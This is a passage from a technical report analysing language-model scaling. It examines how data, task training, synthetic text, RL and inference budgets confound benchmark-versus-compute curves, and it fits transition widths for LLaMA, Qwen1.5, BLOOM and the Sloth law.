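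Data and design may matter more than that small gain on MMLU suggests. The scale-only predictor received parameter and token counts separately, which gave it more information than training compute alone provides. If some Pythia models are in the training set and others in the test set, a count of 300 billion tokens also partly identifies the family. Very high token counts are typical of recent recipes, so the predictor can attribute improvements to scale that came from elsewhere. However, Liu and colleagues selected features by how much each reduced the error on these same models, which may exaggerate the fuller predictor's advantage.

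The share of code was among the most informative features. According to the fitted predictors, more code goes with higher HumanEval scores and lower scores on language tasks such as HellaSwag, with a reasonable compromise at 15% to 25%. Most architectural choices other than scale had only minor effects. Liu and colleagues caution that these are associations, and that causal claims would need new training runs. The CodeLlama comparison supports at least the direction of their result on code.

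Better recipes had already shifted apparent thresholds in 2022. Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, on which GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B score near random while PaLM 62B scores above it. PaLM 62B has fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. They suggest that its data may have been better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or that architectural details such as splitting numbers into digits may have helped. Nobody had tested these differences separately because this would be too expensive.

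The size of this shift is hard to determine. By 6ND, PaLM 62B used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, only 0.04 OOM less than GPT-3. The shift is therefore at least 0.04 OOM, but this comparison can't set an upper limit because the GPT-3 family has no larger model that might have crossed the threshold. The way each model split its compute between parameters and tokens could also contribute. PaLM 62B has about 13 tokens per parameter and almost no penalty from its split, so correcting for this turns its 0.04 OOM deficit against GPT-3 into a 0.17 OOM lead.

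In a follow-up experiment, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) changed PaLM's training objective by briefly continuing its training on a mixture of tasks that included filling in missing stretches of text. On three of the BIG-Bench tasks, performance began to climb at 62 billion parameters instead of 540 billion. PaLM has only three sizes, so the threshold moved from somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters to somewhere between 8 and 62 billion, a shift of anywhere from almost nothing to 1.8 orders of magnitude. These tasks were among the most striking cases, but averaged over all 21 tasks in the suite, the largest model improved by 5.4% in relative terms.

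### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without showing it the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewriting documents as questions, and choosing a data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard the practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it gives models an advantage that isn't reflected in their training compute.

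One study compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them by release date at November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. LLaMA gains about 25 points on MMLU per order of magnitude of compute, so the 7.3-point gap corresponds to roughly 0.3 orders of magnitude.

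The researchers then fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. This took very little compute compared with pretraining. Afterwards the gap was 0.5 points on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained the most, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points.

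To check the method, they took only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each on task data. The fine-tuned copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the gaps between old and new models. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then reduced each gap to 0.6 points. The procedure clearly removes an advantage from task training, but this check alone doesn't show that it would preserve an advantage from another source, such as cleaner data.

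A second experiment avoids this weakness because it changes only the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions, evaluators usually check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Asking MMLU's questions in the continuation format shrank the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. Most of their lead on MMLU therefore reflects skill at multiple-choice questions, with little sign of greater knowledge.

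Qwen1.5's pretraining text includes instruction data, which may explain why the small Qwen model does far better than BLOOM on MMLU's multiple-choice format but not on HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared Qwen1.5 with Llama 2 and Pythia. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 was ahead at every level of compute, and Pythia never rose above chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning, the three families followed similar trends.

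Task training can't fully explain BLOOM's low score, because LLaMA-30B, which like BLOOM predates November 2023, scores 28 points higher on MMLU with less compute. BLOOM's training text covers many languages and may have included less of the English material that MMLU tests, but LLaMA-30B also scores higher on XWinograd, the multilingual benchmark in Ruan and colleagues' data (77.1% to 73.6%). The cause of the remaining difference is unclear.

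Fine-tuning also lowered the compute at which ability seems to emerge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the older models' accuracy with a line that stays at chance up to a compute threshold and then rises. Without task training, the threshold on MMLU was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 examples, to 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 and to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000, a total shift of 1.4 OOMs. Over the same steps, the variation in accuracy explained by a single straight line in log compute rose from 63% to 95%. Much of the flat stretch before the apparent jump therefore came from models that couldn't yet handle the format. Because the fitted line has no upper plateau, these results don't give a 10%-to-90% width.

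The 1.4 OOMs are much larger than the 0.3 OOM that corresponds to the average gap on MMLU. Near the threshold, a little task training raises accuracy visibly above chance, whereas models well above the threshold can already answer multiple-choice questions. A single offset per family can't describe an effect that changes this much along the curve.

Training recipes may also have improved even when models score equally at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which by the refitted Chinchilla formula is equivalent to losing about 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute. Llama 2 70B loses almost none. If the formula holds so far outside the range of data it was fitted to, better training data or other improvements must have made up the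 difference. The smaller model is also cheaper to run, a benefit that a plot of accuracy against training compute doesn't show.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that equal fine-tuning requires a substantial amount of task data to make models comparable, and that such data are expensive or unavailable for many tasks. If a developer trained on proprietary task data, outsiders may be unable to obtain equivalent data.

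### Compute that the axis leaves out

The estimate 6ND counts only the compute used to train a model on its own tokens, so it leaves out the compute behind any synthetic training text, which other language models wrote. Much of the training text for Microsoft's Phi models is synthetic. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, phi-1.5 scores 43.9% on MMLU with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama-2-7B used 72 times as much compute for the same score, an offset of 1.9 orders of magnitude.

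Part of that advantage may come from compute that someone else used to generate the training data. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 175 billion parameters generated 20 billion tokens to train a model the size of phi-1.5. This would take 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, six times phi-1.5's training compute, and counting it would move the smaller model 0.8 OOM to the right. Training the larger model would have taken even more compute, but that model has many other uses, and there is no obvious way to divide its training compute among them.

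Synthetic text also tends to resemble benchmark questions. When Liu and colleagues sampled text from models without a prompt, the Phi models produced an unusually large number of question words, a sign of training on questions and answers. The Phi models' efficiency doesn't extend to every benchmark, however. On XWinograd, where guessing gives 50%, phi-1.5 scores 51.1% and Pythia-70M scores 51.0% with about a ninth of the compute.

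The usual estimate also undercounts the compute used in distillation, where a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. The estimate counts only the small model's training, which takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The larger model has to process the same text, which takes another 2 FLOP for each of its own parameters per token. If the larger model is ten times the size, it uses 20 FLOP for every 6 that the estimate counts. The true total is then 4.3 times the estimate, or 0.6 OOM higher, even without the compute used to train the larger model.

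Reinforcement learning (RL) raises a different problem. In RL, which follows pretraining, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Including that compute would move the model only 0.02 orders of magnitude along the compute axis. But Khatri and colleagues credit RL with many of the most important recent model abilities, including extended reasoning and work as an agent, so its effect on ability is out of proportion to the compute it adds.

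RL's share of training compute has been growing. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. If a developer started from R1-Zero's 3.75% and raised RL compute tenfold with the same pretraining, total compute would rise by 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOM). A second tenfold increase would make RL compute larger than pretraining compute and bring the combined rise to 0.7 OOM.

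Adding RL compute to pretraining compute would also treat an operation in one stage as equivalent to an operation in the other. Khatri and colleagues instead keep the base model fixed and fit an S-curve to accuracy on held-out mathematics problems against the logarithm of RL compute. The curves for different recipes differed in where they levelled off as well as in how quickly they rose. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, for example, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. An efficiency offset can't express a difference in ceiling, because a model whose curve levels off at 0.52 won't reach 0.6 however much RL compute is added.

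The score also depends on inference compute, which a model uses while answering. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven demanding benchmarks. They let the models submit repeated answers and, on the five non-cyber benchmarks, allowed roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and on several other benchmarks, but some benchmarks showed weaker gains.

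Newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small token budget can therefore understate the lead of a new generation over an old one. If the newer models also used more training compute, the small budget flattens the curve of score against training compute. Two evaluators could plot the same models at the same training compute and find different transition widths because they allowed different numbers of tokens.

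Pretraining compute still describes the accuracy of the 56 base models studied by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues very well, once all the models have had the same task training. Their fitted line, which also allows for a gap between old and new models, explains 99% of the variation in scores on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. These models have up to 70 billion parameters and did not go through a large RL stage. This report has no comparable result for reasoning models, whose scores depend on pretraining, RL and the inference budget together.

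Outsiders can't estimate the training compute of many of the most capable models. Ruan and colleagues found no public parameter or token counts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the Claude models in their collection. They list a parameter count for Mistral-7B but no token count, so they have no compute estimate for that model either. Even when developers publish both numbers, they leave out instruction-tuning data because it is usually a small share of the total and hard to estimate. An estimate for a recent model would also need to account for the amount of RL, the source of any synthetic text and the size of any model used for distillation.

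## Three ways to fit the same models

Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 both have several models on the rising part of the MMLU curve, so the same data can be used for separate fits for each family, a shared-slope fit and full pooling. Ruan and colleagues list scores for four LLaMA and seven Qwen1.5 models, but not for the 110-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. In the table below, rescaled accuracy is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, and the last column is its logit. The bottom row is the largest BLOOM model, which is added to the fits later.

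| Model | Compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ compute | MMLU accuracy | Rescaled accuracy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.02 × 10²² | 22.60 | 35.69% | 0.143 | −1.79 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.80 × 10²² | 22.89 | 47.61% | 0.301 | −0.84 |
| LLaMA-30B | 2.73 × 10²³ | 23.44 | 58.45% | 0.446 | −0.22 |
| LLaMA-65B | 5.48 × 10²³ | 23.74 | 63.93% | 0.519 | 0.08 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.20 × 10²¹ | 21.86 | 39.35% | 0.191 | −1.44 |
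| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2.59 × 10²² | 22.41 | 46.71% | 0.289 | −0.90 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.76 × 10²² | 22.76 | 56.52% | 0.420 | −0.32 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.68 × 10²³ | 23.23 | 61.97% | 0.493 | −0.03 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.36 × 10²³ | 23.53 | 69.36% | 0.591 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 7.68 × 10²³ | 23.89 | 74.30% | 0.657 | 0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.30 × 10²⁴ | 24.11 | 77.20% | 0.696 | 0.83 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3.87 × 10²³ | 23.59 | 30.85% | 0.078 | −2.47 |

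### A separate line for each family

Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With x for log₁₀ compute, y for the logit, and x̄ and ȳ for their means, its slope is

β = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

For LLaMA this is 1.23 / 0.79 = 1.55 logits per OOM, which gives a width of 4.39 / 1.55 = 2.8 OOMs. For Qwen1.5 it is 4.03 / 3.97 = 1.02 logits per OOM, which gives a width of 4.3 OOMs.

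The standard error of a slope is s / √Σ(x − x̄)², where s is the typical distance of the points from the line. LLaMA's points scatter by 0.27 logits and Qwen1.5's by 0.09. LLaMA also covers a narrower range of compute, so its standard error, 0.31, is nearly seven times Qwen1.5's 0.046. A 95% interval extends either side of the slope by the standard error times a factor that is larger when there are fewer models. The factor is 2.57 for seven models, which leave five degrees of freedom after fitting a slope and a position, and 4.30 for four models, which leave two.

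LLaMA's slope could therefore be between 0.24 and 2.86, and Qwen1.5's between 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing 4.39 by these limits gives widths of 1.5 to 18 OOMs for LLaMA and 3.9 to 4.9 for Qwen1.5. If compute quadruples every year, going from 10% to 90% would take two and a half to thirty years on LLaMA's interval.

LLaMA's interval is lopsided because a width is a ratio with an uncertain denominator. A common shortcut approximates such a ratio by a straight line and gives a symmetric interval. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) finds that this works very well when the denominator is large compared with its error but fails when the denominator is close to zero. For LLaMA, whose slope could be as low as 0.24, the shortcut would give 0.4 to 5.2 OOMs, which includes implausibly sharp transitions and leaves out many of the gradual ones that the data allow. The classic solution, Fieller's method, keeps every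 value of the ratio that the data don't reject. Because a width's numerator is a constant, this amounts to dividing that constant by the limits of the slope's interval.

The bootstrap, another common way to get intervals, refits the curve to many random resamples of the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses it for S-curves that relate accuracy to prediction error on the benchmark, with a separate curve for each benchmark and training dataset. Four LLaMA models are too few for the bootstrap, because one resample in 64 would contain the same model four times, and a slope can't be fitted to a single model.

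LLaMA's steeper slope depends on a single model. Without LLaMA-7B, the other three lie almost exactly on a line whose slope gives a width of 4.0 OOMs, close to Qwen1.5's 4.3. Leaving out any other LLaMA model gives a width of 2.4 to 2.9. Qwen1.5's width stays between 4.2 and 4.5 whichever model is left out. But a poor fit alone doesn't justify removing LLaMA-7B, and its score is well above chance.

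The limited number of test questions doesn't explain LLaMA's scatter either. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU with a test set of 14,079 questions. With that many questions, the random choice of questions moves a score by about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.02 to 0.04 logits for the eleven models. LLaMA's scatter is several times larger, so most of it must come from differences between the models or from a true curve that isn't logistic.

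The strength of the evidence that the two families have different slopes depends on how this scatter is modeled. If LLaMA and Qwen1.5 share one underlying scatter, a slope difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If each family has its own, it would arise about 20% of the time. Separate scatters look more realistic because the observed values differ threefold, but LLaMA's estimate has only two degrees of freedom. The fits therefore provide only weak evidence about whether the slopes are different or equal.

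If the separate fits are taken at face value, their lines cross. Qwen1.5 would need 1.1 OOMs less compute than LLaMA to reach a rescaled accuracy of 10% and 0.4 OOM less to reach 50%, but LLaMA would need 0.4 OOM less than Qwen1.5 to reach 90%. The lines cross beyond the compute of the largest LLaMA model, so the only support for the crossing is the assumed shape of the curve.

### One slope and two positions

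The shared slope is the within-family slope described earlier. It combines the numerators and denominators of the two separate slopes:

β = (1.23 + 4.03) / (0.79 + 3.97) = 1.10 logits per OOM.

The width is 4.0 OOMs, with an interval of 3.3 to 5.0. Qwen1.5 has 83% of the weight because it has more models and they span more compute, so the fitted slope is much closer to Qwen1.5's than to LLaMA's. Weighting each family by the precision of its own slope would cut LLaMA's weight from 17% to 2% and give a width of 4.3 OOMs, nearly the same as the Qwen1.5 estimate.

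Borrowing Qwen1.5's slope narrows LLaMA's interval from 1.5–18 to 3.3–5.0. Most of this precision comes from assuming that both recipes turn extra compute into logits at the same rate, rather than from the LLaMA data. If that assumption is wrong, the narrow interval could be centred on the wrong width for LLaMA. The interval is slightly broader than the one for Qwen1.5 alone because the fit must also account for LLaMA's larger scatter.

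The shared-slope fit gives a single value for the efficiency offset, unlike the two crossing lines. At equal compute, Qwen1.5 scores 0.64 logits higher than LLaMA. Dividing this vertical gap by the slope of 1.10 gives a horizontal gap of 0.58 OOM, so Qwen1.5 needs about a quarter of LLaMA's compute for the same score. This offset is again a ratio, but now both the numerator and denominator are uncertain. Fieller's method gives an interval of 0.3 to 0.9 OOM, which corresponds to between half and an eighth of LLaMA's compute.

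A single shared slope can fit the data well even when the families' slopes differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) fits one slope to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. The outcome is the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that it completes half the time. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Across all 30 data points, the shared slope explains 90.6% of the variation that the constants do not. On the MMLU data for LLaMA and Qwen1.5, the same measure is 94%, even though the separate slopes are 1.55 and 1.02. Allowing two slopes raises it only to 97%. Compute varies so much within each family that almost any reasonable rising line explains most of the variation.

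### One curve for both families

Full pooling fits one line to all eleven models, without using the family labels. The slope is 1.09 and the width is 4.0 OOMs, practically the same as with a shared slope, but the width's interval grows from 3.3–5.0 to 2.9–6.5 OOMs.

The width hardly changes because the two families have almost the same average compute, 10²³·¹⁷ FLOP for LLaMA and 10²³·¹¹ for Qwen1.5. Only 0.2% of the variance in log compute lies between families, so the offset barely tilts the line. It mostly adds scatter, raising the typical distance from the line from 0.22 to 0.40 logits and nearly doubling the standard error of the slope. By the earlier formula, fitting accuracies rather than logits would widen the pooled curve by less than 0.1 OOM, because the offset is small compared with the width.

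The two fits agree only because of which models happen to be in the pool. With only the three smallest Qwen1.5 models alongside the four LLaMA models, the shared-slope width would be 3.1 OOMs and the fully pooled width 5.2. With the three largest Qwen1.5 models instead, the shared-slope width would still be 3.1, but the fully pooled width would be 2.7. The Qwen1.5 models are more efficient than the LLaMA models. The small ones average 0.8 OOM less compute than LLaMA, so their efficiency raises the left end of the pooled line and flattens it. The large ones average 0.7 OOM more compute, so their efficiency raises the right end and steepens the line.

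### Adding BLOOM

BLOOM-176B has more compute than most of the other eleven models and a lower score than any of them. Adding it to the full pool pulls down the right side of the line, which reduces the slope to 0.86 and increases the width to 5.1 OOMs. An equally inefficient model with below-average compute would have steepened the line.

The interval changes even more than the width. The slope's interval now runs from −0.004 to 1.73, which includes zero, so the transition width has a lower limit of 2.5 OOMs and no upper limit. Franz explains that a ratio has a bounded interval only when the interval of its denominator excludes zero. He also cites a proof that any method that always returns a bounded interval can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. The symmetric shortcut has this problem, since it would give an upper limit of 10.2 OOMs even though the data don't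 rule out larger widths.

Adding BLOOM doesn't change the slope or its interval in the shared-slope fit. BLOOM gets its own position, 2.0 OOMs to the right of LLaMA's curve, and its line passes exactly through its only point. Because the family has only one model, subtracting its mean compute and mean logit leaves zero for both, which adds nothing to either sum in the slope. The interval stays the same because the new point adds one degree of freedom and fitting BLOOM's position removes one.

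| Fit | Models | Slope (logits per OOM) | Width (OOMs) | 95% interval | Scatter (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA alone | 4 | 1.55 | 2.8 | 1.5–18 | 0.27 |
| Qwen1.5 alone | 7 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 3.9–4.9 | 0.09 |
| Shared slope | 11 | 1.10 | 4.0 | 3.3–5.0 | 0.22 |
| Full pooling | 11 | 1.09 | 4.0 | 2.9–6.5 | 0.40 |
| Shared slope, with BLOOM | 12 | 1.10 | 4.0 | 3.3–5.0 | 0.22 |
| Full pooling, with BLOOM | 12 | 0.86 | 5.1 | 2.5–no limit | 0.87 |

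BLOOM contributes one model here only because its four smaller models score between 24.2% and 26.7%. The smallest has no logit. The logits of the next three fall as compute rises (−3.76, −3.83 and −4.08), almost certainly because of noise. Including these three would lower the shared slope and raise its width from 4.0 to 4.7 OOMs, a larger change than pooling LLaMA and Qwen1.5 made, even though the three models show no visible skill at MMLU.

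Several other families also have at most one model clearly above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The three with up to 13 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and only the largest, at 43.9%, clearly beat chance. According to Wei and colleagues, only the largest model in Gopher, an earlier DeepMind family, is well above chance, as in Chinchilla. Pythia has no usable points because even its largest model fails to beat chance, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also notes.

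Researchers commonly leave out points at the bottom of the curve. Whitfill and colleagues dropped the smallest Qwen 2.5 model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because scores were approaching the guessing level. Khatri and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning curves were more stable without the earliest, low-compute part of training. These exclusions are sensible, but the fitted width then describes only models above the bottom of the curve, and it depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

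### Assumptions behind the intervals

The intervals leave out any uncertainty about the curve's floor and ceiling. A ceiling of 100% is doubtful for MMLU. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. A perfect model marked wrong on all of those questions would score 93.5%. With that ceiling, LLaMA's width falls from 2.8 to 2.7 OOMs, Qwen1.5's from 4.3 to 3.9 and the shared-slope width from 4.0 to 3.7. The real ceiling may be higher, because a model can still pick the expected answer to an unclear question. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which they say may be evidence of memorisation.

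The alternative is to estimate the ceiling from the data, as Khatri and colleagues do for reinforcement learning. With LLaMA, this would mean fitting three parameters to four points. Qwen1.5 has more models, but none near the top of the curve, so its scores are little help in estimating where the curve levels off.

A straight line may also be the wrong shape. In both families, the smallest and largest models lie below their family's fitted line, which suggests that the logit rises more slowly at high compute. Whitfill and colleagues saw a similar levelling off and suggested that the balance between parameters and training text was changing within families. When they replaced each model's compute with the amount needed to reach the same predicted loss under the best split between the two, the variation explained by their shared slope rose from 90.6% to 94.9%.

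The same correction doesn't help with LLaMA and Qwen1.5. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, it increases LLaMA's width from 2.8 to 3.2 OOMs and Qwen1.5's from 4.3 to 6.0, and a shared slope explains 91% of the variation, down from 94%. The effect on Qwen1.5 is large because its smallest model has by far the largest allocation penalty. The formula is less reliable at such extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, so 6.0 is not necessarily a better estimate than 4.3. But changing the axis could move Qwen1.5's width far outside its interval of 3.9 to 4.9, which only measures scatter around a line on the chosen axis.

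The calculation also assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others. But models in a family share most of their recipe, so an unusual choice in that recipe can shift neighbouring sizes together and bend or tilt the whole line. Repeated training runs at each size would separate random variation between runs from effects of the recipe, but the published scores cover only one model per size.

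All of the intervals describe only the families in the data. The shared-slope interval of 3.3 to 5.0 OOMs applies to a third family only if that family has the same slope. To drop that assumption, a researcher could treat the two slopes, 1.55 and 1.02, as a sample of two from all possible families. Their average is 1.28, but with one degree of freedom, the 95% interval for the average runs from −2.1 to 4.7. Because this interval includes zero, two families alone put no upper limit on the width that corresponds to the average slope.

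## Shared slopes tested on many families

Two families are too few to settle whether different recipes share a slope. Maia Polo and colleagues provide a broader test with Sloth, a scaling law they first posted in December 2024 and last revised in December 2025. Sloth gives each family its own position but uses the same slopes for all of them, with data from 30 families and 12 benchmarks.

### How Sloth works

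Sloth rests on the idea that a few latent skills lie behind all benchmark scores. Nobody measures a latent skill directly. Researchers infer it from the way scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. For one model on one benchmark, with d skills, the law is

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(κ + λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_dθ_d).

The θs are the model's skill levels, which are the same on every benchmark. The λs are weights that describe how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and κ sets how hard it is. Each skill level in turn depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

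θ = α + β_N ln N + β_D ln D + β_ND ln N · ln D.

Each skill has its own three slopes, which all families share. Only α differs between families. Economists use the same formula, called a translog production function, to relate a firm's output to its inputs. In their version, α measures how efficiently the firm uses those inputs. In Sloth, α accounts for everything about a family's recipe other than size and token count, such as data quality.

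The product term lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much text it is trained on. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate it with plots of two hard benchmarks. Pythia's scores on these hardly rise with model size, while those of Qwen2, which was trained on far more text, rise steeply. The shape of the S-curve may explain part of this contrast more simply. The curve is flat near chance whatever its slope in logits, and weak models tend to score near chance on hard benchmarks.

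Using skills also reduces the number of parameters. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and f families, Sloth has 69 + 3f parameters, whereas a compute law with a separate position for every family on every benchmark has 36 + 12f. For 30 families, the totals are 159 and 396. The efficiency offset between two families can still vary by benchmark, as it does for Qwen1.5 and BLOOM, but only in ways that three skills can express. Maia Polo and colleagues used the fitted weights to name the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

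The law has two versions. The basic version uses the logistic curve for σ and, on most benchmarks, fixes the floor at the accuracy of random guessing. The full version learns the shape of σ separately for each benchmark, using a small neural network whose output can only rise as its input rises.

### Predicting large models from small ones

The scores come from two editions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, each with six benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues tested one family at a time. In the first experiment, the training data included only the smallest model of the test family, and they used the fitted law to predict the scores of the larger ones. A single model can determine a family's position but not its slope, so every prediction relied on slopes learned from other families.

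They compared Sloth with two variants of the ordinary compute law, both with one slope per benchmark for all families. One variant also shared the position across families, as Owen does, and the other gave each family its own position. The table shows the mean absolute error for six general-purpose families, in percentage points, averaged over the older leaderboard's benchmarks. The Sloth columns use three skills.

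| Family | Compute law, shared position | Compute law, own position | Basic Sloth, own position | Full Sloth, own position | Full Sloth, shared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Falcon | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
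| Average of the six | 8.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Giving each family its own position in the compute law cuts the error from 11.0 to 2.3 points for Yi-1.5 and from 10.5 to 2.9 for Llama 3. It makes no difference for Falcon and makes the predictions worse for Pythia and Gemma. Each family's position is estimated from one small model, and if that model scores near chance, its score gives little information about where the family's curve lies.

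In full Sloth, a shared position does almost as well as separate ones for these six families, with an average error of 5.5 points instead of 5.3. One likely reason is that Sloth takes the token count as a separate input, which can account for some of the differences between older and newer recipes. The token count does not make up for the differences in families that specialise in code. With a shared position, full Sloth's error is 14.4 points on CodeLlama and 14.9 on DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 5.3 and 9.5 when they have their own positions. The results also vary by benchmark, and Maia Polo and colleagues recommend the shared position only for some benchmarks.

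The assumed shape of the curve matters about as much as the position. Basic Sloth, which keeps the logistic curve, has an average error of 7.6 points for these families, compared with 6.2 for the compute law with separate positions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* also found that this compute law, with one slope in log compute and a position for each family, predicted held-out models slightly better than the paper's own skill-based law, which did about as well as Sloth.

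In a second experiment, the training data included the two smallest models of the test family, so the compute law could also have a separate slope for each family. Basic Sloth, which uses common slopes, had an error of 9.3 points for Falcon, compared with 20.3 for the compute law with separate slopes. The errors were 6.7 and 18.5 for Qwen2, and 5.7 and 8.8 for Llama 2. For Qwen1.5 they were nearly equal, at 10.3 and 10.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slopes, because Sloth also treats model size and training tokens as separate variables and models the benchmarks jointly.

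Separate slopes do badly here because extrapolation magnifies errors in the scores used to fit them. Llama 2's 7B and 13B models are 0.27 OOM apart in compute, and the 70B model is another 0.73 OOM beyond them. A straight line through the first two must therefore be extended by 2.7 times the distance between them. If the 13B model scores 0.1 logits too high, the prediction for the 70B model is 0.37 logits too high. With a slope estimated from other families, the same error moves the prediction by only 0.05 logits, because the family's position is an average over both models.

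### What the errors leave open about widths

A common slope can predict better than separately fitted slopes even when the true slopes differ. Suppose that family slopes average 1.2 logits per OOM with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each model's logit scatters around its family's line with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a family has two models 0.27 OOM apart, the standard error of its fitted slope is 0.1 × √2 / 0.27 = 0.52. Using 1.2 for every family gives a smaller typical error of 0.3, yet about a third of the families have widths outside the range from 2.9 to 4.9 OOMs. The common slope predicts better because it avoids the noise in the separate fits, so its success is little evidence that the families are similar.

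Errors of the size in the table are also consistent with quite different widths. In the middle of the MMLU curve, 5 percentage points correspond to 0.27 logits. If the true slope is 1.2, which gives a width of 3.7 OOMs, a prediction one OOM ahead will miss by at most 5 points for any assumed slope between about 0.93 and 1.47, which correspond to widths of 4.7 and 3.0 OOMs. For a prediction half an OOM ahead, the same margin allows widths from 2.5 to 6.6 OOMs. A test on much larger models would constrain the slope more, provided their scores are not close to the ceiling.

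Sloth's common slopes don't imply a common width in compute, because parameters and tokens have separate effects. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers share the same slopes on some benchmark, where a tenfold increase in parameters adds 2 logits, a tenfold increase in tokens adds 1 and the product term is zero. A developer who keeps the token count fixed, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, gets a curve 2.2 OOMs wide. One who increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion gains 1.5 logits per OOM of compute and gets a width of 2.9 OOMs. One who trains ever longer at a single model size gets a width of 4.4 OOMs.

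With a product term, the width also depends on the token count itself. Two families that each keep their token count fixed, one at 300 billion and the other at 3 trillion, would have different widths. If both parameters and tokens grow, the logit is not a straight line in log compute, and the formula 4.39 / β doesn't apply. Sloth reduces to a law in compute alone only if β_N equals β_D and β_ND is zero. A researcher who wants to quote a width from Sloth must therefore first specify how the family grows, for example at 20 tokens per parameter. In the full version, the researcher must then read the 10% and 90% points from the learned curve.

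The fitted effects of size and tokens look uncertain. For a budget of 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, Maia Polo and colleagues calculate that 5.4 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens are best for reasoning, and 160 million parameters and 6 trillion tokens are best for knowledge. Each result sits at a limit they set to stay within the range of the data, so without the limits the formula would give even more extreme splits. The knowledge split has almost 38,000 tokens per parameter, far more than any family in the earlier table. When every family has a free position, the estimate of β_D depends on families whose token count varies between sizes, and the count is constant within GPT-3, PaLM and Pythia.

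### Borrowing parameters from other families

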